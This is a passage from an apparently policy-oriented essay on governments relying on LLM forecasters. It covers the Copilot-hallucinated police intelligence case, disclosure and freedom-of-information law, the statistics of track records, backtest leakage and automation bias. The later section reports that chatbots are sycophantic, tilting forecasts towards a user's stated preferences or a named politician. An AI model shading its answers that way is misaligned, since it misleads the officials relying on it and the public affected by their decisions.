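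Those claims concerned violence around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in November 2024, which had changed the force's mind about admitting the fans. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the written report, most of them about Amsterdam. According to the report, Maccabi fans had thrown innocent people into the river, but Dutch police told inspectors that one person went into a canal, and he was a Maccabi supporter. The report also claimed that 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed, while the Dutch commanders said 1,200.

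The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key Amsterdam claims came from Copilot, but it did not publish a full list of them. People were responsible for at least some of the errors, so an "AI-assisted" label would have exposed only part of the problem. Guildford described the 5,000 figure as a professional assumption, and Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had led the force to overstate the danger from Maccabi fans.

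Parliament received two wrong explanations for the West Ham error before the right one. The UK Parliament transcript of 1 December 2025 records Guildford blaming "social media scraping". When an MP suggested an AI search, he replied, "not at all". On 6 January, in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he attributed the error to a Google search and told MPs, "We do not use AI." His assistant chief constable, Mike O'Hara, also said AI had not been used.

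Guildford wrote that he learned about Copilot on 9 January, and he corrected his evidence three days later. By then a member of the force had told Cooke's inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination". The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, since nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. It found that the use of Copilot was apparently unauthorised and that others in the force knew about it by 6 January. It also criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", because MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier.

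No AI register would have caught this, and other checks failed too. Guildford told MPs that a review by the national football policing unit had supported the force's decisions, and the elected police commissioner initially said he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence. The truth emerged because the Dutch police disputed the report in the press, MPs kept asking questions, and inspectors interviewed 20 people and collected about 200 documents. Few decisions will attract that much attention. Even in this case, the inspectors could not establish what the Dutch police had said at a crucial meeting, because an officer had disposed of his handwritten notes.

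The Jerusalem Post reports that Guildford retired in January after the Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him. In August the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

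### Asking ministers for their prompts

Freedom-of-information requests can reveal prompts that registers leave out. New Scientist used one to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. AlgorithmWatch describes them as seven fairly simple questions. He asked which podcasts to appear on, what "digital inclusion" meant, and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The answer to the last question could have influenced policy, though nothing released shows that it did. The government refused later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious".

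AlgorithmWatch sent similar requests in Germany. The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. Yet he had told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often used them, especially Claude, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. Both statements can be true if the ministry counts this use as private, but then a request limited to official use reveals almost nothing. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär, and the chancellery's reply was overdue.

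Small changes to a prompt can alter the advice a language model gives. In small-scale tests, AlgorithmWatch asked language models which policy the evidence most strongly supported, and told them the answer was for a particular politician. In one example, replacing a centre-left politician with a centre-right one reversed the answer. Other examples showed no such effect. A legislator who sees only the resulting briefing can't tell whether the prompt's mention of a politician affected the advice.

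### The American order on "gold standard science"

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, that could in principle require agencies to disclose much more. It covers scientific information, including models and statistics, that an agency expects to have a clear and substantial effect on important policies or private decisions. Agencies must publish the data, analyses and models behind such information, and the models' source code where applicable. They must also acknowledge uncertainty and aim for results that others can reproduce.

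The 72% heating-oil forecast would probably qualify. But the duty covers only material the agency has, with exceptions for national security and confidential business information. A department that rents an LLM forecaster has its own prompts and saved outputs, but not the model's parameters or the vendor's code. It could publish enough for critics to examine the forecast, but not to reproduce it. The order also exempts risk models that agencies use to choose whom to investigate.

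Outsiders can't sue to enforce the order, so compliance depends on the administration. Many scientists objected that it puts political appointees in charge of enforcing scientific standards. An appointee could reject an inconvenient forecast because it can't be reproduced, yet accept a convenient one with the same flaw. Publishing the material for every influential forecast would limit this, because critics could then compare the two.

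### Privilege, secrecy and contracts

Governments keep some internal advice secret so that officials will speak candidly. The US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold documents that are part of their deliberations and predate the decision. In 2021 the Supreme Court applied this exemption to draft opinions on how a proposed rule would affect endangered species. Publishing an LLM's forecasts will not make them less candid, because the model has no career to protect. This reason for secrecy therefore applies more to the official's questions and comments than to the forecast itself.

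American law also gives agencies an incentive not to cite forecasts as reasons for their decisions. An agency that expressly adopts an internal document as the reason for its decision generally loses the privilege. The Department of Energy will have to release the forecast if it cites the 72% in its rule, but may be able to keep the forecast secret if officials are persuaded by it and justify the rule on other grounds. The gold standard order narrows this loophole for influential models by requiring staff to get written permission from the head of the agency before using the privilege to withhold them.

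British law makes a more useful distinction, because its exemption for policy advice stops covering statistical information once ministers have made the decision it informed. A forecast of a 30% chance of flooding arguably counts as statistical information, although the accompanying rationale might not. Other exemptions, such as those for national security and commercial interests, could still apply.

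Trade secrets are another obstacle. In 2019 the US Supreme Court made it easier for the government to withhold business information that a company customarily keeps private and provides on an assurance of privacy. A vendor could easily claim that its scaffold and correction formula fit that description. Agencies also tend to buy commercial software on the vendor's standard licence, which protects the vendor's secrets and may not cover access for a legislature or an auditor.

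Governments can classify even the existence of a forecast. A forecast of a coup might reveal what a government's spies know, so a small committee of legislators with security clearance may be the only outside body that sees it. The committee can question officials but can't easily ask independent forecasters for a second opinion.

### Forecasters that publish their own errors

Fiscal forecasters face many of the same pressures and disclose far more. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the forecasts that the government bases its budgets on, and must by law assess their accuracy every year. Its reviews separate errors in the forecast from differences caused by policies the government announced later. The US Congressional Budget Office regularly compares its economic forecasts with those of the White House and private forecasters.

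A ministry could review a machine forecaster in the same way. Once a year it could publish every resolved forecast, the average Brier score, and the score that past frequencies alone would have achieved. The list would have to include forecasts that officials ignored. The OBR publishes its forecasts when it makes them, so it cannot quietly drop a bad one from its review, but a ministry with private forecasts could do so unless it had sealed them in a numbered log.

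These reviews can also expose faults in the information a forecaster received. In 2024 the OBR reviewed its March forecast of departmental spending and found that the Treasury had not told it about £9.5 billion of pressures on budgets. An LLM forecaster that relies on a ministry's own reports could be misled in the same way, and reviewers could not identify the cause from its score alone.

The comparison has limits. The OBR has named leaders who answer questions from MPs, and it forecasts many of the same quantities every year. A ministry might ask an LLM forecaster about floods, rice and migration in the same month, so its errors would be harder to explain. But publishing the results would be much cheaper than producing an OBR review, because software can do most of the scoring.

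### When disclosure does harm

Full and immediate disclosure would sometimes defeat the purpose of the forecast. If an inspectorate published each factory's predicted chance of breaking safety rules, and visited only those above 15%, the owners of a factory at 8% would know they could take less care over safety without being visited. If it also published the sources its forecaster uses, factory owners could try to plant reassuring stories in them.

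Publishing a forecast can also change the event it predicts. Suppose the ministry announces a 70% chance that its neighbour will ban rice exports. Traders rush to buy, prices in the neighbouring country rise, and its government becomes more likely to impose a ban. If the announcement raises the true chance from 70% to 85%, the system's expected Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.15, and it looks more accurate because its forecast made a ban more likely.

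A flood forecast carries much less of this risk, because publishing it does not affect the river. People respond by moving their animals and belongings, which is the purpose of a warning. Ministries should therefore have to justify keeping a forecast of a natural hazard secret. They have a better case for secrecy with forecasts about markets, crime and foreign governments.

Acting on a forecast can likewise make the forecast impossible to check. The Aston Villa match passed without major disruption, although police made 11 arrests at demonstrations outside. Because the Maccabi fans were absent, the outcome does not show whether the police were right about what would have happened if the fans had come.

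Delaying publication solves many of these problems. The US Federal Reserve releases its staff's economic forecasts after about five years, when they can no longer move markets. Five years is too long for most ministries, because the minister responsible will probably have left by then. The rice forecast could come out in December, when the question resolves, or once the ministry has finished buying. Even a short delay requires keeping the forecast secure until its release. In November 2025 the OBR accidentally let people read its forecast online before the Chancellor's Budget speech. Bond prices moved at once, and the OBR's chairman resigned within days.

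Confidential disclosure suits forecasts that must stay secret for longer. The Home Affairs Committee read police intelligence logs and other private evidence and relied on them in its conclusions. This allowed it to report that Copilot was the source of more than one false claim. But the public must trust the committee's reading and still can't check which Amsterdam claims came from a chatbot.

### How much should a public body say?

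Fourie and colleagues offer a standard for disclosure in their CRAFT principles (control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency). They argue that policymakers should say where and how they used a language model, and say more as its role moves from polishing the wording to contributing to the substance. An official who asks a chatbot to correct her grammar would need to say little, but a forecast that helps decide whether to move $4 million of relief supplies is a matter of substance and would require fuller disclosure.

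Their paper follows its own rule. It discloses that a language model helped to collect and synthesise sources, criticised parts of the text, drafted the summary table and assisted with the final edit. It doesn't name the model or give the prompts, which is reasonable for a policy brief but would be too little for a forecast. For the flood decision, the ministry could publish a note like this:

> On 3 June the ministry used an LLM forecaster (name and version) to estimate the chance of a severe flood by 30 September. The estimate was 30%, and separate runs ranged from 22% to 54%. The deputy minister relied on it when approving the relief on 9 June. The full log is available to the audit office.

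Unlike a register entry, a note of this kind links the system to a decision, and it would take a few minutes to write. The weakness of the CRAFT standard is that officials judge for themselves how large a role the model played, and they may prefer to call it small. The principles don't specify who should check the officials' judgment.

British police inspectors have since recommended something similar. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that members of safety advisory groups should declare any use of AI tools, and that a person should always verify AI-generated material. In the West Midlands case, a declaration signed by the chief constable would have been false, because he did not know about the search. The person who types the prompt has to declare it first, and each later document that uses the information has to include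 that declaration.

That person also needs to be able to safely admit using AI. West Midlands Police have barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional, and TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) describes a misconduct investigation into a senior Derbyshire officer. Discipline may be justified in such cases, but if staff expect punishment for any chatbot use, some will keep using one and stop mentioning it. A public body that wants honest declarations should punish concealment and careless checking more severely than AI use.

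## How much can a short track record prove?

Once a ministry discloses that it relied on an LLM forecaster, auditors will want to know why it trusted the system. The ministry will probably cite a track record, such as a score on a public benchmark or results on a few dozen of its own questions. These records are evidence, but they usually support a weaker claim than vendors make.

### Level with superforecasters, within a margin

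In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs ForecastBench, announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Assuming that each system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, FRI calculated how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. This probability, called a p-value, was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a gap real.

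A test with too few questions will miss most real differences between forecasters, so failing to find a gap does not show that there is none. If a system's Brier score were 0.01 worse than a superforecaster's, a test of 100 questions with typical random variation in the scores would miss the gap about 90% of the time. A vendor could therefore make its system look equal to a superforecaster just by running a small test. Showing that two forecasters are about equal requires deciding beforehand how large a gap would matter, then collecting enough data to rule out a gap of that size.

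FRI warned that its human forecasts dated from 2024. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the newest AI systems have answered none of the same questions as those superforecasters, so FRI adjusts the scores for difficulty. The mathematician MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, thinks there is "no fair way to compare scores in different tournaments". Someone who always forecasts the historical chance of rain scores 0.25 where it rains every other day and 0.09 where it rains one day in ten, with no more skill in the second place.

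Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the comparison, but its *Not So Fast* fairly objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although experiments have found that teams do better. FRI planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reported in October that FRI was still gathering forecasts, and no results seem to have appeared by early December.

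The forecasting website Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, because its professionals and bots answer the same questions within days of each other. Its score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professional team's. On 99 questions in spring 2026, Metaculus found that the ten best bots scored −1.25 against ten professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. If the professionals had given the actual outcome a 60% chance, that interval would correspond to the bots giving it between 57% and 61%. A year earlier the bots had scored −20.03, which would correspond to 49%.

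An interval like this is more useful to a ministry than a p-value because it puts a bound on how far behind the bots could plausibly be. Wilson reports that the gap shrank to 0.26 points in summer, but the p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points, so the summer result is less precise than the spring one. Four of the ten professionals also ranked above every individual bot.

These contests are less useful for choosing between vendors. The top ten bots in spring averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points on Metaculus's leaderboard, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide, so none was clearly better than the others. Metaculus picked its bot team using one set of questions and compared it with the professionals on another, because a bot that comes first on any set was probably lucky. A ministry should likewise choose a vendor using one set of questions and test it on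 another.

### Has any forecaster beaten the market price?

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where a price or an average of users' forecasts already gives a probability. Forecasters see this figure before they answer. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, as one would expect if the model mostly copied them.

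*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters with the market. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was reliably better. The correction matters because, with so many forecasters, some will look better than the market by luck. Dominus counts 90 that might have been neither better nor worse than the market, and chance alone would make about two of those look better. Cassi's system and the median of the superforecasters were the only two that did so before the correction.

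Dominus thinks both results deserve attention anyway, because other people had singled out these two forecasters before the analysis. That is a good argument for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but a weaker one for Cassi, which FRI had singled out because it ranked first on much the same data.

The benchmark was also slightly harder to beat than the headline finding suggests. The analysis used the market price on the day forecasts were due, but forecasters were shown a price from ten days earlier. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, so a forecaster could have improved on the price it was shown and still lost. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 69 beat the older price, though Dominus did not test how many of those were lucky.

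FRI also ran its own basic models with and without the price. Without it, they scored 51.5 on an index where answering 50% to every question scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. With it, they scored 68.1, which is lower than the 70.9 they would have scored by copying the price. These models lacked the search tools of the leading systems, so the figures understate the accuracy a ministry could buy.

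If a market already covers a question, an official can read the price for free. An LLM forecaster is most useful where no market exists, as with the river flow at the North Bridge gauge, and a score it earned when it could see a market price is weak evidence of how well it forecasts such questions. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market, but the system wrote in its rationale for one decision that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

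### How many questions does it take?

The size of the difference a ministry needs to detect depends on its decisions. On average, a forecaster that states a probability f when the true chance is q has a Brier score (f − q)² worse than one that states q. Being ten percentage points off on every question, for example by forecasting a 30% chance of a flood when the true chance is 20%, therefore worsens the score by 0.01. AI forecasts improve by that much in about seven months at the rate Bastani and colleagues estimated in early 2026.

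The standard formula for the number of independent questions needed to detect a gap is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here d is the gap, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between two forecasters' scores on the same question. The 1.96 keeps the risk of announcing a gap that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power). If s is 0.15, detecting a gap of 0.01 takes 7.84 × 225 = 1,764 questions. Detecting a gap of 0.02 takes 441, because doubling the gap divides the number of questions by four.

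A ministry that scored five questions a week would need nearly seven years to score 1,764. By then its vendor would have replaced the model many times, and AI forecasters in general would probably have changed by far more than the difference it was testing for.

The standard deviation s of 0.15 is an assumption, roughly right for two forecasters who disagree by 15 percentage points on questions with even odds. Forecasters who mostly agree need fewer questions. The superforecasters' results against the market on 57 questions, as Dominus reports them, imply a standard deviation of about 0.065, which would reduce the number of questions needed from 1,764 to about 330. A ministry should estimate s from its own first hundred questions and redo the calculation.

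Researchers' samples can also be too small. One test in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of errors that AI forecasters share, used 179 questions and had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it observed. The paper suggests that about 500 questions would have been enough, but its standard error implies that the test needed about 1,300.

Rare but serious failures need a different calculation. Suppose a ministry checks 50 forecasts and finds that none relied on an invented source. If the true failure rate were 6%, there would still be about a 5% chance of this result, since 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, under which the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n cases without a failure. At a 6% failure rate, a ministry that commissions 200 forecasts a year would get about 12 with invented sources. It would need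 about 300 clean cases to bring the upper limit down to 1%.

### Why the useful record is shorter than it looks

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent, but many forecasts succeed or fail together. After the US midterm elections, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reported that its forecasters scored 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket (lower is better). They had given the Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan better chances than the market had, and all three won. A single national swing towards the Democrats could have helped all three win.

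If the results of n questions have an average correlation r with each other, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.2, the 16 races are worth only four. The reported scores also assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, where counting continued. A Republican win there would have raised the superforecasters' score to 0.108, a bigger change than their whole lead over Polymarket. A ministry has the same problem when it asks about floods, harvests, food prices and displacement in one year, because all four depend on the same monsoon.

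Benchmark questions also differ from the ones ministries ask. FRI generates half of ForecastBench's questions by applying templates to data series such as share prices, and Good Judgment mocks one of the market questions, on whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. Metaculus's spring questions were closer to policy, but they all resolved within about five months. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks AI systems are now close to human performance, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he compares their recent tournament successes to exhibition results.

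A good average record can also hide bias in high-stakes areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Language models may overestimate the risk of rare disasters. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on forecasting events in computer games and an epidemic simulator. The researchers replayed each simulated world 1,000 times from the same moment to approximate the true probabilities. In a city-building game, every model overestimated the rare events. The events' true chance averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%.

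An error of that kind could lead to the wrong decision in the earlier example, where $2 million of relief would avert a $50 million loss, so acting is worthwhile only if the chance of the loss is above 4%. A ministry that got a forecast of 5% whenever the true chance was 1.5% would send relief every time and lose money on average. Yet the error would raise the expected Brier score by only (0.05 − 0.015)² ≈ 0.001, far too little to detect in a record of a few hundred questions.

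The best current systems may do better than these results suggest, because Lee and colleagues ran the models with little reasoning and no forecasting scaffold, and the more capable models overestimated less. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) argues instead that more capable models forecast worse when it matters most. Its evidence comes from epidemics, housing markets and hyperinflation, but includes only 12 episodes of hyperinflation. This disagreement is a good reason for a ministry to keep a separate track record for rare, damaging events.

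Good general forecasters have also done badly at predicting progress in AI. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. That miss alone could be chance, but underestimating progress every year suggests a systematic error.

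Finally, a model's track record may not apply to its next version. When Metaculus ran many models with the same prompt in spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points and the newer GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6. The confidence intervals overlap, so GPT-5.2 may be just as good, but nobody could have safely assumed it would be better. The old record is still some evidence, since successive versions have much in common. When the ministry accepts the update, it should write down its judgment of how much weight the old record deserves.

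### Backtests can leak the answers

Vendors can build a long record faster by backtesting, which means asking a system about past events and telling it to ignore anything that happened after a chosen date. A vendor might then claim that its forecaster would have anticipated nine of the last ten floods on the ministry's river. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak into such a test.

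The choice of questions can leak the answers. Suppose a backtest run in 2026 includes the question "Will the old dam fail before 2035?" Because the deadline is nine years away, the question can already have an answer only if the dam has failed. A system that used this clue could score perfectly on such questions without any information about dams. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could already be confirmed.

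News coverage can also distort the choice of questions. If a company shut down in 2024, journalists wrote little about it in 2025, so a program that generates questions from 2025 news will rarely produce any about it. A forecaster working in 2024 would have faced many questions about that company's future, and the backtest leaves them out.

Search engines leak information about later events in subtler ways, even when they return only pages from before the chosen date. In one example, a search returned an older article on the mechanics of the Electoral College, which was relevant to the query only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In the flood case, a routine engineering report from May might rank first because people began reading it after the embankment collapsed in August. The forecaster would then appear to have found the key document.

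The model may also have read about the flood during training. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes ways to measure this leakage and adjust scores for it. Until those adjustments have been tested against live results, a ministry should use backtests to find faults, such as misread units in river data, and live forecasts to judge accuracy.

### Distant outcomes and the branch not taken

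A live test has to wait for the outcome, which can take years. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two AI systems whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. They put the probability at 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5% to 10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could be making the same mistake, and nobody can check before 2040. The systems' good short-range record supports such a forecast only if the same skills work over 14 years.

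Lee and colleagues found one sign that a short track record may not show how well models forecast further ahead. Outcomes should exceed a sound 75th-percentile forecast about a quarter of the time. In a strategy game, 56% of outcomes exceeded the models' 75th-percentile forecasts for 150 turns ahead, so the models had underestimated how large the quantities could become. Forecasts of historical measles cases in the United States had the same flaw.

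If-then forecasts, which predict what would happen under each option, have a problem that a longer track record can't fix. As with the ozone limit, only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked against what happened, so no track record can confirm the predicted difference between options that justified the choice.

Using forecasts to choose between plans also distorts the scores of the forecasts that can be checked. Suppose the true chance of serious hunger in the river districts is 15% under either of two relief plans, and the system's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 10% or 20%. The estimates are right on average. But a ministry that always picks the plan with the lower estimate will act on an estimate of 10% three times out of four and 20% the rest of the time, an average of 12.5%, while hunger will still follow in 15% of cases. The record will make the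 system look too optimistic, and the ministry will get worse results than it expected.

Companies already sell if-then forecasts, but Alexander reports that when FRI tested AI systems on them about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. He adds that an if-then forecast may not tell the ministry what its own action would change. Places where officials move supplies early may suffer more hunger than others because officials act where the danger is greatest.

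Simulations are one of the few ways to see both what happened and what would have happened otherwise. In the strategy game, Lee and colleagues told each model one true fact about the future and asked it to revise its forecast. When the fact mattered, the models revised in the right direction between 86% and 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. On average, the revisions barely improved accuracy.

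The models did better in the epidemic simulator, where the researchers asked them how many people would become infected after a vaccination campaign. All 23 models with complete answers beat a simple forecast that ignored the vaccine. But for the same epidemics without vaccination, only 7 of 24 beat a set of textbook equations for how disease spreads. A health ministry should probably start with an established model of that kind where one exists.

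A ministry can sometimes observe what happens both with and without an intervention. If it has supplies for only 10 of 20 similar districts, it can choose the 10 by lottery and compare the two groups. This directly tests the forecast of how much difference the supplies will make, and it may be fairer than letting officials choose. It won't work for decisions that apply everywhere at once, such as a national air-quality standard.

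### Hurricanes: a forecaster that gets checked every day

The US National Hurricane Center's experience shows why AI weather models have earned trust much faster. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the center has used AI models since June 2025 and now ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools. On average, that model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) found that, through 6 September of the 2026 season, the model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and was about as accurate on storm strength.

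The center issues a new forecast every six hours while a storm is active, and within five days it can compare each predicted position with where the storm went. A storm that lasts a week can produce more than 25 forecasts. Because these forecasts are correlated, a season with 14 storms provides much less evidence than a few hundred independent forecasts would. But each forecast is more informative than a yes-or-no question, because the center can measure how far the storm was from its predicted position, such as 40 miles, and in which direction. If a flood forecast at 30% doesn't happen, that outcome reveals little about whether 30% was right.

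Older models and human forecasters also predict the same storms at the same time, so nobody has to adjust for how hard each storm was to predict when comparing their accuracy with the AI model's. The center's forecasters still issue the official forecast. If the AI model fails on an unusual storm, they can turn to other models and have experience judging when to do so.

An LLM that predicts coups or export bans has few of the advantages of AI weather forecasting. The events are rare, the questions change every time, and there is often no established forecaster to compare it with. The success of AI in weather forecasting is therefore weak evidence that it can forecast politics, though the way weather forecasts are tested is a good example for ministries to follow.

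### How to act on thin evidence

The cheapest way to get evidence is to run the new forecaster alongside the existing ones without acting on its forecasts. It would get the same questions as the ministry's hydrologists and analysts, at the same time. The ministry should also score two simple baselines, the historical frequency and any available market price. Alexander paid $8 for his forecast about respiratory infections, so 1,764 forecasts at that price would cost about $14,000, far less than the human experts' time.

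If the AI forecaster is better, a seven-year trial would also leave people exposed to floods that the ministry could have prepared for. The standard of proof should therefore depend on what the forecaster would replace. A district with no hydrologist needs only a system that beats the historical frequency, even if it doesn't equal a superforecaster. In the earlier example, always forecasting the usual 20% scored 0.16 and a useful system scored 0.12. The ministry could detect that gap of 0.04 with about 110 independent questions.

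The ministry can then rely on the system in stages. It might begin with background reading, move on to formal advice about cheap and reversible decisions, and use the forecasts for large sums only after they pass a test written in advance. It can also give a new forecaster partial weight and increase that weight as the record grows. Averaging the 30% flood forecast with the historical rate of 20% gives 25%, which still justifies spending $4 million to avert $20 million of losses, but not $5.5 million, for which the threshold is 27.5%.

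The ministry should also set rules for withdrawing the system in advance, because officials who have come to depend on a forecaster will find excuses for a bad year. Suppose it will drop the system if the average Brier score is more than 0.01 worse than the hydrologists'. After 100 questions, again with a standard deviation of 0.15, this rule would have a 25% chance of rejecting an equally good system and the same chance of keeping one that was truly 0.02 worse. After 441 questions, both risks fall to about 8%. An early breach should therefore lead to an investigation and a return to shadow running, and only a later one should end the contract.

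Some triggers don't require statistics. If the system cites an invented source, it could be suspended until the vendor explains the error. After a major model update, it could return to shadow running. Permission to rely on the system could also expire each year unless renewed.

A fixed cut-off can tempt a vendor to misreport its probabilities. MacKay recalls leading a football prediction tournament with a few games left and submitting more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, to protect his lead. A vendor just short of the cut-off might instead exaggerate its forecasts, hoping for a lucky recovery. MacKay advises making any bonus proportional to the score, so that honest probabilities pay best. The ministry could also avoid telling the vendor how close it is to the cut-off, and let someone who had no part in buying the system decide whether to withdraw it.

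## How do officials and citizens respond to machine advice?

Officials may give a new forecaster more weight than their ministry's rules say it deserves, or none. Psychologists call it automation bias when people follow a machine too readily, and algorithm aversion when they reject machine advice they should have taken. Researchers in public administration add selective adherence, where people follow a machine mainly when it agrees with what they already believe. For example, an official who expects a dry summer might accept a 10% flood forecast but send a 40% one back for checking.

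### Over-reliance is real but uneven

The best-known test with officials is a set of three Dutch experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, the algorithm had no more influence than the expert. The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether a machine or a person had made the prediction.

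The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Their test for automation bias measured only whether people trusted a machine more than an expert, so it would have missed participants who trusted both too much.

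Findings on automation bias depend heavily on who takes part in the study. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

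A more recent experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly. They then saw advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. When the AI's advice was wrong and the picture showed enough to reveal the error, the comparison group followed the advice an estimated 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. Training may explain the gap, but so may timing, because the comparison group took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

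The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. A ministry would want its officials, too, to judge an adviser by its track record rather than by whether it is a machine.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion a much bigger problem than over-reliance. That figure is doubtful because the public's total of 1,592 trials is close to the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4 of 9 conditions = 1,560), so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who was right from the start and kept their answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

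AlgorithmWatch warns that chatbots can be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to adjust their answers to the user's apparent preferences. Some official guidance encourages staff to tell the chatbot whom a briefing is for. An official who adds that the minister expects a dry summer may get a lower flood forecast, and then accept it because it matches what everyone in the office already thought. If her colleagues write similar prompts and get similar forecasts, their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

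### How far do people move towards an AI's answer?

Other experiments ask people for an estimate before and after they see the advice, which shows how much they change it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 Americans estimate from photographs the probability that a person was over 21. Participants gave one estimate, saw an AI recommendation ("more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21") and gave a second. Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, participants moved towards the recommendation by an average of only seven percentage points.

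People changed their estimates most when they had been nearly certain and the AI contradicted them. They changed them less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when the AI confirmed a confident view. Under standard probability theory, people who are unsure should move more than people who are nearly certain and contradicted. Suppose the advice is right 80% of the time. Someone who sees a 50% chance that a person is over 21 should move to 80% after the AI advises "over 21", a change of 30 points. Someone who starts at 5% should move only to about 17%, a change of 12 points. Participants showed the reverse pattern, even those who were told how accurate the AI was.

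People changed their judgments more when the advice contradicted them than when it agreed, which doesn't fit a simple account of selective adherence. But judging a stranger's age doesn't provoke the loyalties or prejudices that a policy question can. A flood forecaster also gives a number, so the official knows how far to adjust as well as in which direction.

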